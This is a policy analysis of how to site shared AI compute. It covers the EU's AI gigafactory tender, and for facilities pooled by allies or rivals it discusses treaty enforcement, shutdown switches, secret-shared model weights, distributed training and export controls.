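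One compromise is to send only some of the work abroad. Cathy Li told the Davos session that many countries already keep AI training within their borders but allow inference, the running of a finished model, to happen abroad. That would help a government that wants a chatbot for its citizens, but not states that pool compute to train advanced models, because training is the work they would be sharing.

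Data embassies also protect one guest from one host. A facility owned by several rivals would need rules between the owners too. Each owner could have its own locked room that the host could not lawfully enter, but the facility would then be closer to several private data centres than to a joint one.

### How much a treaty restrains a determined host

The seizure of the American embassy in Tehran is the clearest test of the rule that embassy premises are inviolable. Iran had accepted that rule in the Vienna Convention, but when militant students seized the building and took hostages in November 1979, its government endorsed what they had done. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to free the hostages that December and ruled against it in May 1980, and Iran ignored both decisions. It released the last 52 hostages in January 1981, after 444 days, as part of a deal over Iranian assets,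 about $12 billion of which the United States had frozen.

American control of Iranian money probably did more to end the crisis than the court's judgment, but the judgment made it easier for other countries to agree that Iran was in the wrong. International law also allows a state injured by a breach to suspend some of its own obligations in response, within limits. A treaty can therefore make a seizure more damaging to the host, even though no court can send troops to reverse it.

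Suppose a host would gain 50 by seizing a shared plant, and its partners could together impose penalties of 80. If the rules are vague, half the partners may accept the host's excuses and impose none, which cuts the penalties to 40, less than the host's gain. A clear treaty that persuades every partner to take part raises them to 80, enough to make seizure a net loss. But if the host would gain 200, the treaty would not deter it. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from seizing a facility might well value it that highly.

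Treaties work more reliably in smaller disputes, where both sides want the partnership to last. Baiterek's claim went to a court acceptable to both governments, and the spaceport kept operating. Rules on taxes, visas and accidents also keep minor disagreements from becoming tests of strength. Members can also insure against expropriation. Export insurance covered some of the French companies' losses at Eurodif.

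The law can protect a partner's money and shares more easily than its use of the facility. Iran got its loan back but no uranium, and Russia can vote on the budget of a laser that its institutes cannot use. An investor might tolerate that, but a state that joined a strategic facility to keep up with a rival would lose what it joined for, even if it kept its shares.

A slow settlement would do more harm to the owners of a seized data centre than to those of an enrichment plant. Iran and France took 12 years to settle their dispute, and an enrichment plant was still useful at the end of it. Companies usually write off AI servers after five or six years, so if a court took that long to rule on a seized data centre, its chips would be obsolete by the time the owners got them back.

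## How the European Union is siting its AI gigafactories

The European Union is choosing sites for up to seven AI gigafactories, its name for very large data centres that train and run AI models. Companies will build and own them, and the EU and national governments will buy part of the computing time. Bids for the three largest closed on 3 December 2026, and bids for the other four are due by 4 February 2027.

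The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is running the selection. The EU and a group of European countries set it up in 2018 to buy supercomputers together, so it has already had to decide which countries would host shared machines.

### LUMI: ten countries and one site in Finland

In 2019 EuroHPC JU chose sites for its first eight supercomputers, each in a different country. One of the largest, LUMI, went to a former paper mill in Kajaani, a Finnish town with plenty of hydroelectric power. Finland shared the national part of the bill with nine partners, including Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU. LUMI opened in 2022 as the most powerful supercomputer in Europe.

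The EU paid half of the LUMI supercomputer's budget of about €202 million, Finland paid about a quarter, and its partner countries paid the rest. They divide the computing time in the same proportions, so a country that paid €10 million can give its researchers about 5% of it. Finland's larger payment gave it more computing time, so it was not mainly a premium for hosting. The European Space Agency aims for a similar balance through "geographical return", which awards contracts to each country's firms roughly in proportion to its contribution, but computing hours are much easier to count.

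The partner countries gave up little by letting Finland host the LUMI supercomputer, since their researchers use it over the internet. EuroHPC JU owns the supercomputer, and a Finnish company, CSC, runs it.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports 12 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", which help companies and researchers use supercomputers for AI. The most powerful of the 12 supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, is among the world's top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Each gigafactory should eventually have at least three to four times JUPITER's capacity.

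### What the tender offers

EuroHPC JU opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the gigafactories into two groups, called lots, and measures their size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. The JUPITER supercomputer has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists 18 member states that signed the joint procurement agreement, ten as "participating" and eight as "contributing". The participating states appear to be the candidates to host a full gigafactory, while the contributing states could support a smaller site or buy computing time.

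| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for each at first | €100m | €200m |
| Possible EU money for each expansion | up to €400m | up to €800m |
| Participating states | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
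| Contributing states | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden | none |

The tender converts other chips into H100 equivalents with a formula that combines their speed at several levels of numerical precision. A chip that scores twice as high as the H100 counts as two H100s, so 20,000 of them would meet a minimum of 40,000. These facilities are large for Europe but not by world standards, since the American company xAI had about 100,000 H100s at a single site in 2024.

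The EU has committed only €1 billion in total for the first phase of the seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted the gap between the headline figure and the money committed. A company therefore has to plan a full-size gigafactory without knowing whether the EU will help pay for the expansion.

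The EU also cannot pay more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which includes chips, storage and dedicated cooling but not the building. To collect the full initial €200 million, a Lot 2 consortium (a group of companies bidding together) must spend at least €1.18 billion on equipment. If it installed 40,000 H100-equivalents at €20,000 each, its equipment would cost €800 million and the EU would pay at most €136 million.

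The cap could matter more after the expansion. A Lot 2 site would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the maximum €1 billion from the EU over both phases. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, so some winners may never qualify for the full amount.

National governments must at least match what the EU pays. If they match it exactly, public money equals at most 34% of the equipment cost, and the companies pay the rest, plus the cost of the building and electricity. The EU pays in instalments over five years, starting when the site is ready to operate. The companies therefore have to finance construction themselves, though the promise of public customers should make borrowing easier.

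### How a country becomes a host

A government has to promise money before it knows which companies will win. EuroHPC JU explained in guidance written before the call that this promise covers any gigafactory selected in the country. If EuroHPC JU selects none there, the government pays nothing. A bid is ineligible if its host state has not made a formal commitment.

This rule avoids the problem CERN had with Germany, which could threaten to leave if it lost the site. A government that loses its bid for a gigafactory has no national contribution to withdraw. It still pays into the EU budget, but it cannot easily stop the other sites by withholding that money.

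The companies choose the site and prepare the bid. Among other things, they have to show that they control the land and can get planning permission and enough power. A company under EU control must lead the consortium, and the gigafactory must be in an EU member state.

Five to seven technical experts then assess the bids, and three to six financial experts advise on whether the plans are affordable. The final score is

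$$S=0.5X_1+0.25X_2+0.25X_3$$

where $X_1$ covers technical quality, expected impact and finances, $X_2$ covers size and services, and $X_3$ covers the price of computing time. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and the others get fewer in proportion. In the tender's own example, a price about 12% above the lowest earns 89.55 points, which costs the bidder only 2.6 points in the final score.

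The weights given to each criterion can decide who wins, as the Belgians pointed out when CERN scored its candidate sites. Suppose one bid scores 90 for quality, 60 for size and 70 for price, and another scores 76, 90 and 80. If quality counts for 50% and the other two for 25% each, the second bid wins by 80.5 to 77.5. If quality counts for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the first wins by 82.5 to 78.7. EuroHPC JU published its weights before companies submitted their bids, but companies had already expressed interest in 2025, so the officials who set the weights had some idea of who would compete.

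The Executive Director of EuroHPC JU turns the scores into a ranking for each lot and can suggest changes to the experts' order. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board makes the final choice.

EuroHPC JU says that member states have no role in evaluation and selection. One reason is that EU law limits government aid to companies, and a payment is more likely to count as aid if the government picked the winner. But the European Commission and the participating states make up the Governing Board, so governments could still try to trade votes there for sites, though they would have to depart from a ranking by independent experts.

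The funding that host countries promise can also change the result after bids are scored. If two German bids came first and second in Lot 2 but Germany had promised money for only one gigafactory, the second-placed bid would drop out, and a lower-ranked bid from another country could take its place. EuroHPC JU expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, and this funding limit makes that more likely without setting a quota.

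Good bids that do not win go on a reserve list for 12 months, and the board can extend this period by up to another 12. Some of these bids could still win if more EU money becomes available.

### What the other states get

The joint agreement allows countries that do not host a gigafactory to buy computing time from any selected site, but does not require it. People and companies in participating countries can also use the capacity that the EU buys. A state without a gigafactory therefore does not get the jobs or control of the site, but it still has some access to computing capacity.

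A government has to pay for a gigafactory only if it is in its own country. Other member states contribute mainly through the EU budget and must buy any reserved time they want. For LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, by contrast, nine non-host countries helped to pay and each received a fixed share of its time.

Even the buyers have limited control. A government training a very large model may need much of a gigafactory at once, but the consortium has to provide that much capacity only on a "best-efforts basis" and has to fit it in with its commercial customers' work. This may be good enough for ordinary research, but a state that needed the capacity in a crisis would want a firmer right to it.

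### Bids that span several countries

A consortium may divide one gigafactory among several member states, with at most one site in each. At least one site must eventually have computing power equivalent to 75,000 H100 chips. A smaller site can receive EU money if fast fibre links connect it to a full-size one and it does something useful for the gigafactory as a whole, such as holding backups or taking over work when the main site is busy.

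If one site is full-size and the others are not, the EU divides its money in proportion to the number of comparable chips at each. If site $i$ has $n_i$ chips and the EU spends $E$ on the project, that site receives

$$E_i=E\,\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

The tender gives the example of a Lot 2 project that starts with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another. The first site has four fifths of the chips, so the EU buys €160 million of computing time there and €40 million at the second site.

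The governments then have to match the €200 million between them. EuroHPC JU says each host has to support only the site in its own country, which suggests they would also pay €160 million and €40 million. But the tender also allows states to meet the total together, and mentions a split of €120 million and €80 million.

If both sites are full-size, however, they get equal shares even if one is much larger. Suppose one site has 150,000 chips and the other 74,000. The smaller site gets 33% of the EU's first €200 million, or €66 million, but with another 1,000 chips it would count as full-size and get €100 million. A consortium whose smaller site is just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to move a few chips there, even if they would be more useful at the larger site.

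The scoring discourages small sites. When the experts score the size of a project divided among several sites, they count only the full-size ones. In one of the tender's examples, a consortium has sites of 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 chips, and the experts credit it with 250,000. A project with 100,000 chips in one country would therefore score better for size than one with 75,000 there and 25,000 in a second country.

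A divided project can win back some points for its expected impact, especially if it helps research and business in several countries. The experts judge whether that is enough. The companies also have to pay for links between the sites and for extra staff, as the owners of any divided facility do.

In *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, Stan (2026) reported in November that Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda were preparing a joint bid. They want to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, but had not yet chosen the Swedish location.

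Finland is a participating state in Lot 1, while Estonia, Latvia and Sweden are contributing states. The consortium will therefore probably bid in Lot 1, with the main site in Finland. Dividing the project could let the other three countries host part of a gigafactory without promising enough money for a whole one, and could make their governments more willing to support the Finnish site.

### Strong interest but slow bids

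In 2025 the EU asked companies whether they might want to build a gigafactory, and received 76 expressions of interest for about 60 sites in 16 countries. It then raised the maximum number it planned to support from five to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. The expressions of interest were not binding, so they were a poor guide to how many companies would bid.

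The official process was also slow. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the call in February 2026 or later, but opened it at the end of July with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

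On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave Lot 1 bidders two more months but left the Lot 2 deadline unchanged. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says member states needed the time to finish their national budgets and commit money. Anyone who had already bid in either lot had to resubmit, because EuroHPC JU replaced the submission links.

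Several Lot 2 countries were still getting ready in the autumn:

- **Spain:** The candidate site is at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. Telefónica, the construction company ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government are among the members of the bid. In September Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported that it was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. The Catalan government approved the sale of more than 13 hectares of land for it in mid-November, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026), about two weeks before bids closed.
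- **Portugal:** The site is at Sines, which has a deep-water port and undersea data cables. The government offered up to €200 million for computing time. The head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said that German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).
- **Germany:** Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, set conditions for taking part because the tender led him to expect too little use of the gigafactory. Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*, reported this along with Telekom's decision to double the number of chips at its own AI data centre in Munich.

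Höttges has an interest in getting better terms from the public buyers, but the Munich expansion makes his complaint more credible. Telekom was willing to invest almost €250 million there after selling out the first stage. That site will use 20 megawatts, while a Lot 2 gigafactory must eventually support 150 megawatts of computing, so Telekom could have plenty of customers for Munich and still doubt that it could fill a gigafactory.

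EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. It may still manage that for Lot 2, but Lot 1 bids do not close until February.

### Does requiring host money produce good hosts?

The strongest argument for the rule is that it excludes countries whose governments are not ready to pay. Without it, a consortium could win with an excellent plan and then wait years for its host to find the money. The Lot 1 delay suggests this risk was real, since some governments had trouble committing funds even before there was a winner.

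But the rule excludes even a site with cheap power and good connections if its government has promised no money. It also reduces competition between countries. If each country hosts at most one full gigafactory, five countries are competing for four places in Lot 1 and five for three in Lot 2. Consortia within a country may still compete with each other, but a country with one decent bid has a good chance of winning.

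Like the host premium for the JET fusion experiment, the matching payment is weak evidence of which country values hosting most, because the minimum payment is the same for every host in the same lot. The payment is also a smaller sacrifice than JET's premium, since the government gets computing time in return. If the government would have bought that time anyway, hosting costs it almost nothing extra.

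A fixed sum is harder for smaller economies to pay. Germany's economy is about 15 times the size of Portugal's, but either country would initially have to provide at least €200 million for a gigafactory that received the full EU amount. After the expansion, the total could reach €1 billion, roughly a third of one percent of Portugal's annual output.

The list of participants, however, does not show a simple advantage for rich countries. Portugal and Greece entered the lot for large gigafactories, while France chose the lot for medium ones and promised €100 million. The nine EU members outside the agreement include the Netherlands, Austria and Luxembourg as well as Bulgaria and Romania. EuroHPC JU told governments that they could plan to use EU recovery funds for their share, which would have made it easier for poorer states to enter. The bias toward rich countries may become clearer when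 hosts have to match the much larger payments for the expansion.

EuroHPC JU defends the scheme as a way to attract private investment, and expects guaranteed public purchases to bring in more than €20 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called European AI "essential for our future independence".

Critics doubt that the gigafactories will make Europe independent. The advocacy group Open Future describes the public funding as guaranteed demand for companies and calls the plan risky in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan pointed out when the call opened that the chips will still be American. The tender encourages companies to add European chips during the expansion but does not require it.

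It also lets large customers, including American cloud companies, run their part of a gigafactory without meeting all the rules on European control. The operator still has to screen their users. This exception may help to fill the gigafactories, which was Höttges's concern, but it weakens the case for publicly funding them for the sake of independence.

### Why fear of seizure plays little part

The states taking part have little reason to fear one another. All 18 except Ireland belong to NATO, and all are subject to EU law. If a host illegally blocked access to a gigafactory, the Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The host would also risk its relations with its main trading partners. If a host seized its site, the other six would keep running, and no single site would be large enough to give the host a decisive advantage.

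The security rules in the tender therefore deal mainly with governments outside the EU. Operational data must stay inside the Union, and qualified staff must run the critical systems from there. A public body must approve major ownership changes and any access by foreign users who might threaten the EU's security. These rules would help if an American court demanded data or a foreign company tried to buy the operator. They would do much less to stop the host country's own police from entering the building.

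The EU also avoided the harder problem of sharing a site with a rival. Companies from more than 60 countries, including the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates, may join a consortium, but China and Russia are not among those countries.

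## Siting AI compute shared by rival powers

Few published proposals for pooling AI compute would put the United States and China in the same data centre. Most would pool compute among allies, and one would let each rival keep its own chips. Even allies have reason to fear the host, because a host that seized the most advanced AI might no longer need them.

### What the proposals say about location

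The most specific plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. It suggests that governments jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join as a non-founding member. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

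Forethought would place half the compute in the United States, partly because electricity is cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand, and partly to persuade Washington to join. The draft treaty leaves open which of the other eight founders would host the second half. A simple majority would decide, because siting is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, which need a two-thirds majority. The United States would hold at least 52% of the votes, so it could place the whole second half with one close ally. The other founders could prevent this by writing their shares into the treaty, as the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission wanted to do with atomic plants.

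*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban large training runs rather than conduct them together. States would have 120 days to gather their chips into centres open to inspection. This requirement would apply to every cluster "within their jurisdiction" with more computing power than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, while smaller clusters might have to move into them. A state could send chips abroad with 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval, but would not have to.

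Each state would therefore keep its chips on its own soil, and nobody would have to choose a host. But the agreement would preserve today's unequal distribution. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the American share of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025 at about three quarters and the Chinese share at 14%. If the agreement collapsed, the United States would start with about five times as much compute as China.

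The arrangement could also collapse with little warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of $10^{24}$ operations. At the same efficiency, a centre with 100,000 H100s would take about three hours. Forethought's treaty would require permission only above $10^{27}$ operations, which the same centre would reach in about four months. Both times are shorter than the year's warning that the American consultants wanted in 1946, though reaching either level would not by itself produce a superintelligence.

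Other proposals give less detail about location. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is an Oxford-led plan for countries other than the United States and China. It calls for "a few core facilities", fewer than the number of member states, so that enough researchers work in one place. It advises members to rely as little as possible on computing in non-member states, but leaves the choice of hosts to the founders.

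*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on one research centre and one to five computing campuses. The research centre would be in a well-connected city that already attracts AI talent. The campuses would need land, fast internet connections and steady clean power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. The proposal names no sites, but separating the research centre from the campuses would give governments two kinds of facility to share out.

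Switzerland took a smaller step in January 2024, when it launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with universities and supercomputing centres. ICAIN helps researchers, especially in poorer countries, use existing supercomputers, so its members have not had to choose a site for a new one.

### Shutdown switches and divided weights

Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres on its soil once the project had created AGI. It suggests giving the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that shut the data centres down. It also suggests encrypting the model weights and giving each founder a part, "if technically feasible", so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. With nine founders, any four could block decryption, but six could decrypt the weights without the United States.

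Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret in this way. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, $s$, and hide that number in a curve:

$$f(x)=s+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3+a_4x^4+a_5x^5$$

The other coefficients are random. The first founder receives the value of the curve at $x=1$, the second at $x=2$, and so on. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and find $s$. Cryptographers use a version that works with remainders instead of ordinary numbers, in which five points reveal nothing about $s$.

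This would protect a stored model, but a host that seized a data centre during training might be able to copy the decrypted weights from the running machines. The members therefore depend mainly on the shutdown switch while the model is in use.

The host could easily defeat a switch that relies on an "off" signal from abroad by cutting the cable. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received permission from the members, so cutting the cable would shut down the host's own machines. The members would still have to decide how many of them must withhold permission to stop the chips, which Forethought leaves open. If one is enough, any member could stop the project during an unrelated quarrel, but if it takes four, the host needs only a few allies to keep the chips running.

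The hardware is not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes the state tampers in secret and fears getting caught, but a host that had openly seized a data centre could take its time dismantling the chips. American companies also design most advanced AI chips, so the other founders would need a way to check that the US government could not bypass the switch.

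### Power and construction time

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that getting a commercial data centre running quickly matters more than the price of electricity. They modelled a 100-megawatt centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost about $543 million of the centre's roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling electricity prices would cost $441 million.

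They estimate how long a project takes from approval to first operation:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| Britain | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians from completed and announced projects, and they leave out early planning and the war with Iran. A long war could push the UAE from first to sixth place for investors.

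Differences in construction time create a problem for rivals that the commercial model does not cover. If a pool put half of its capacity in the United States and half in Germany, and construction started on both at once, all the working capacity would be in the United States for 18 months. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so the members could restore the balance by holding back the American ones. But in the Carnegie model, an 18-month delay costs $877 million for each 100 megawatts, so holding back the American half of a one-gigawatt pool would cost about $4.4 billion.

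A better solution is to pair hosts that can build at similar speeds. Canada, a founding member in Forethought's proposal, would overtake the United States in the Carnegie ranking if American projects slipped by a year, so its lower speed or higher costs would not be a large obstacle. But Canada might not reassure members that fear the United States, because it depends heavily on that country.

### How far training can be spread

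Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates after every batch of data. For this reason, Juijn and colleagues rejected spreading computing across all EU members. They wrote when GPT-4o was new, and methods for training across distant sites have improved since.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes the main alternative, DiLoCo, in which developers divide the chips into "islands", each with its own copy of the model. Each island trains its copy for several steps before exchanging updates with the others, so the links between islands carry much less data.

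A model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one copy over a link of 5 gigabits per second takes 38 seconds, and for a model with a trillion parameters it would take almost an hour. Sending a full copy after every batch would leave the chips idle most of the time, but sending one occasionally, while the chips continue to work, may be tolerable.

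Google DeepMind has tested a version that also lets islands run at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods. In tests on Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Training also continued when engineers disabled whole islands, which could rejoin later.

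Rivals would value that resilience, because the other members could continue training if one host seized its site. But each host would also have a complete copy of the model's weights, which conflicts with Forethought's plan to divide them. Engineers could instead give each site only some layers of the model, but the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and the loss of one would stop the rest.

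Google's model was small compared with the most advanced ones. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, expects distributed computing to supplement the largest clusters without replacing them. *Detection of dark compute* found in simulations that extra islands add little to the total computing needed, unless there are many of them with limited memory and slow links. It notes that nobody knows the true overhead at the largest scale.

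Companies already train large models across more than one data centre. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), though neither has published the distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* judged a much larger training run technically feasible, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The ordinary internet is a poor substitute for such a network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained that way had used about a thousandth of the computing of leading models such as Grok 4.

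For allies, the case for spreading training across several sites is already fairly good. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) conclude that it would make power easier to secure in Europe, because power companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one, and would let more governments share the benefits of hosting. It would not add any chips, however, and at the start of 2026 Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation, compared with about 1.4 million in the United States.

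A hostile host could send false updates that damaged the shared model. Google did not face this risk because it controlled all the islands in its experiment. Rivals' other sites would have to check the updates they received, and nobody has shown that they could do this reliably in a large training run between hostile states.

### What American export rules allow

A neutral country with the land and power for a shared data centre may still be unable to use American chips in it. A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

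BIS (2026) said the aim of the rule was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips. A pool in Switzerland that served Chinese AI companies would do what the rule is meant to prevent. Washington would have to grant a licence or write an exemption into the treaty, and China would want a guarantee that a later president could not withdraw that permission.

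The rule also adds licence requirements for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. It restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries, which have long included Jordan, the host of the SESAME synchrotron, and Kazakhstan, the host of the uranium bank. Washington therefore controls the supply of chips to some of the countries that rivals might accept as neutral.

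American law can also reach a data centre through its operator, as Richardson and colleagues point out, so the members of a pool that included China would have to agree on the operator's nationality as well as the host country.

Each rival could avoid some of these limits by supplying its own chips, much as ITER's members supply their own components. In experiments, Google combined two generations of its chips in one training run, which suggests that identical hardware is unnecessary. Combining American and Chinese chips would be harder, and China could not yet match an American contribution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's production of AI chips in 2025 was between 1% and 4% of the American total.

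### Three ways to divide 100 units

Suppose that A, B, C and D build a pool of 100 units of computing capacity. A pays for 50 units, B for 30, and C and D for 10 each. In normal times, each can use as many units as it paid for, wherever they stand. The members consider three ways to site them:

- **By funding:** Each member hosts what it pays for.
- **With a cap:** No member may host more than 30 units, so 20 of A's move to C and D.
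- **With a neutral host:** Half of the pool goes to a neutral country, N, and the members host the rest.

The table shows how many units each host would hold if it seized those on its soil, with the number left elsewhere in brackets.

| Host | Paid for | By funding | Cap of 30 | Half in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 (50) | 30 (70) | 20 (80) |
| B | 30 | 30 (70) | 30 (70) | 20 (80) |
| C | 10 | 10 (90) | 20 (80) | 5 (95) |
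| D | 10 | 10 (90) | 20 (80) | 5 (95) |
| N | 0 | – | – | 50 (50) |

If each member hosts computing in proportion to its funding, A loses no computing by seizing what it hosts. It has the use of 50 units both before and after the seizure, but afterwards it can ignore the joint rules. B, C and D still have 50 units between them, but B, the largest of the three, has only 30.

Under the cap, A would drop from 50 units to 30 if it seized its site and the others shut it out. The others would then have 70 units after paying for only 50. The 20 units that A keeps abroad therefore work like a deposit, which it forfeits if it breaks the agreement.

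The cap has the opposite effect on C and D. Each can normally use 10 units but could seize 20. This follows from the arithmetic. If a country has the use of $f_i$ units and hosts $h_i$, a seizure changes its computing by $h_i-f_i$. Both sets of numbers add up to 100, so

$$\sum_i (h_i-f_i)=0$$

If one host would lose computing by seizing its site, another must gain, so the members can only choose which hosts gain. They may prefer that C and D gain rather than A, since 20 units are less dangerous than 50.

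A would also want compensation for the 20 units it gave up hosting. Suppose the jobs, taxes and skills from each unit are worth 2 to A but only 1.5 to C or D. A loses 40, while C and D gain 30 together. The cap is worth adopting only if B values the reduction in A's power at 10 or more and is willing to help compensate A.

The cap may not be worth much to B if C and D are A's allies, because the three of them would host 70 units both before and after the change, and B would still host 30. If C and D are B's allies instead, the cap changes an even split between the two sides into 70 units for B's side and 30 for A. As with quotas for atomic plants, members have to decide whether to balance countries or alliances before they can set a useful cap.

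With half the pool in N, A and B each host only 20 units, and either would lose computing power by seizing the units it hosts. But N, now the largest host, would go from nothing to 50 units by seizing those on its territory, leaving the members with only 50 of the 100 they had paid for. Splitting N's units equally between two neutral hosts would halve the number either could seize, though both would still need protection from outside attack.

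Shutdown switches can change these results by reducing what a host gains from a seizure. If the switch works with probability $p$, a host that seizes the $h_i$ units on its territory can expect to keep $(1-p)h_i$ of them. Under the cap, C hosts 20 units and normally uses 10, so it can expect a seizure to leave it with less computing if $p > 0.5$. N normally uses none, so it has no computing to lose. If the members gave N the use of 5 units in return for hosting 50, $p$ would have to exceed 0.9 for N to expect a loss.

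A cap also protects less as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, about 13 months from now, 30 units could do what takes 100 today. A single host could then train a model that once required the whole pool, even if the shares were still equal.

A state that copies the model's weights can run the model on its own chips, which weakens any such balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. Compute outside the pool can matter even more. If A has 200 units in private data centres, B gains little from a 30-unit cap on the shared ones.

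### Which earlier methods carry over

Dividing capacity between sites, as the EU's gigafactory tender allows, suits AI better than it suited ITER, because a data centre consists of many similar machines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the construction cost. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, so using several sites would mainly add to the cost of staff, buildings and fibre links.

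Side payments for the ordinary benefits of hosting are easy to arrange, and they can also be made in computing time. For example, C and D could each give A one of their 10 units in return for hosting more of the pool. A would then have 52 units to use and slightly more to lose by seizing the 30 it hosts. C and D would have slightly less to lose, so a payment in computing time can reduce one state's temptation to seize what it hosts while increasing another's.

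Dividing computing time among members works well while the host cooperates, as it does for the LUMI supercomputer. But a host that seizes the site can cut off every remote user, so the other members need something they can keep at home, which could be a copy of the finished model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the Oxford-led plan, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Members can share the large fixed cost of training, then each run the model for their own people.

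If each member kept a copy of the model at home, non-hosts would still have a working model after the host seized the facility, though they might lack the computing power to train the next one. Home copies would make theft easier and would be incompatible with Forethought's rule that six founders must agree to decrypt the weights. Members would have to choose between preventing any one state from using the model alone and preventing any state from depriving the others of it. Data embassies might protect backup copies in an ordinary legal dispute.

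*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests spreading out the chips. In its plan for an allied project, the partners would train a model on a jointly acquired cluster, then sell or transfer the chips to approved companies or public agencies in member countries. This would limit how long so much computing power stayed in one place. But if the partners replaced the chips with newer ones, the host of the main cluster would always have the best hardware, and the other members would receive its older chips.

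Neutral countries are harder to use as hosts for AI compute than for particle physics, because of the electricity AI compute needs and American export rules. A neutral site would suit a small shared centre better than half of the pooled compute. The United States and China could use such a centre to test each other's models for dangerous abilities while keeping their training chips at home. Seizing the centre would give the host little computing power, though the rivals would still have to protect any model weights they brought there.
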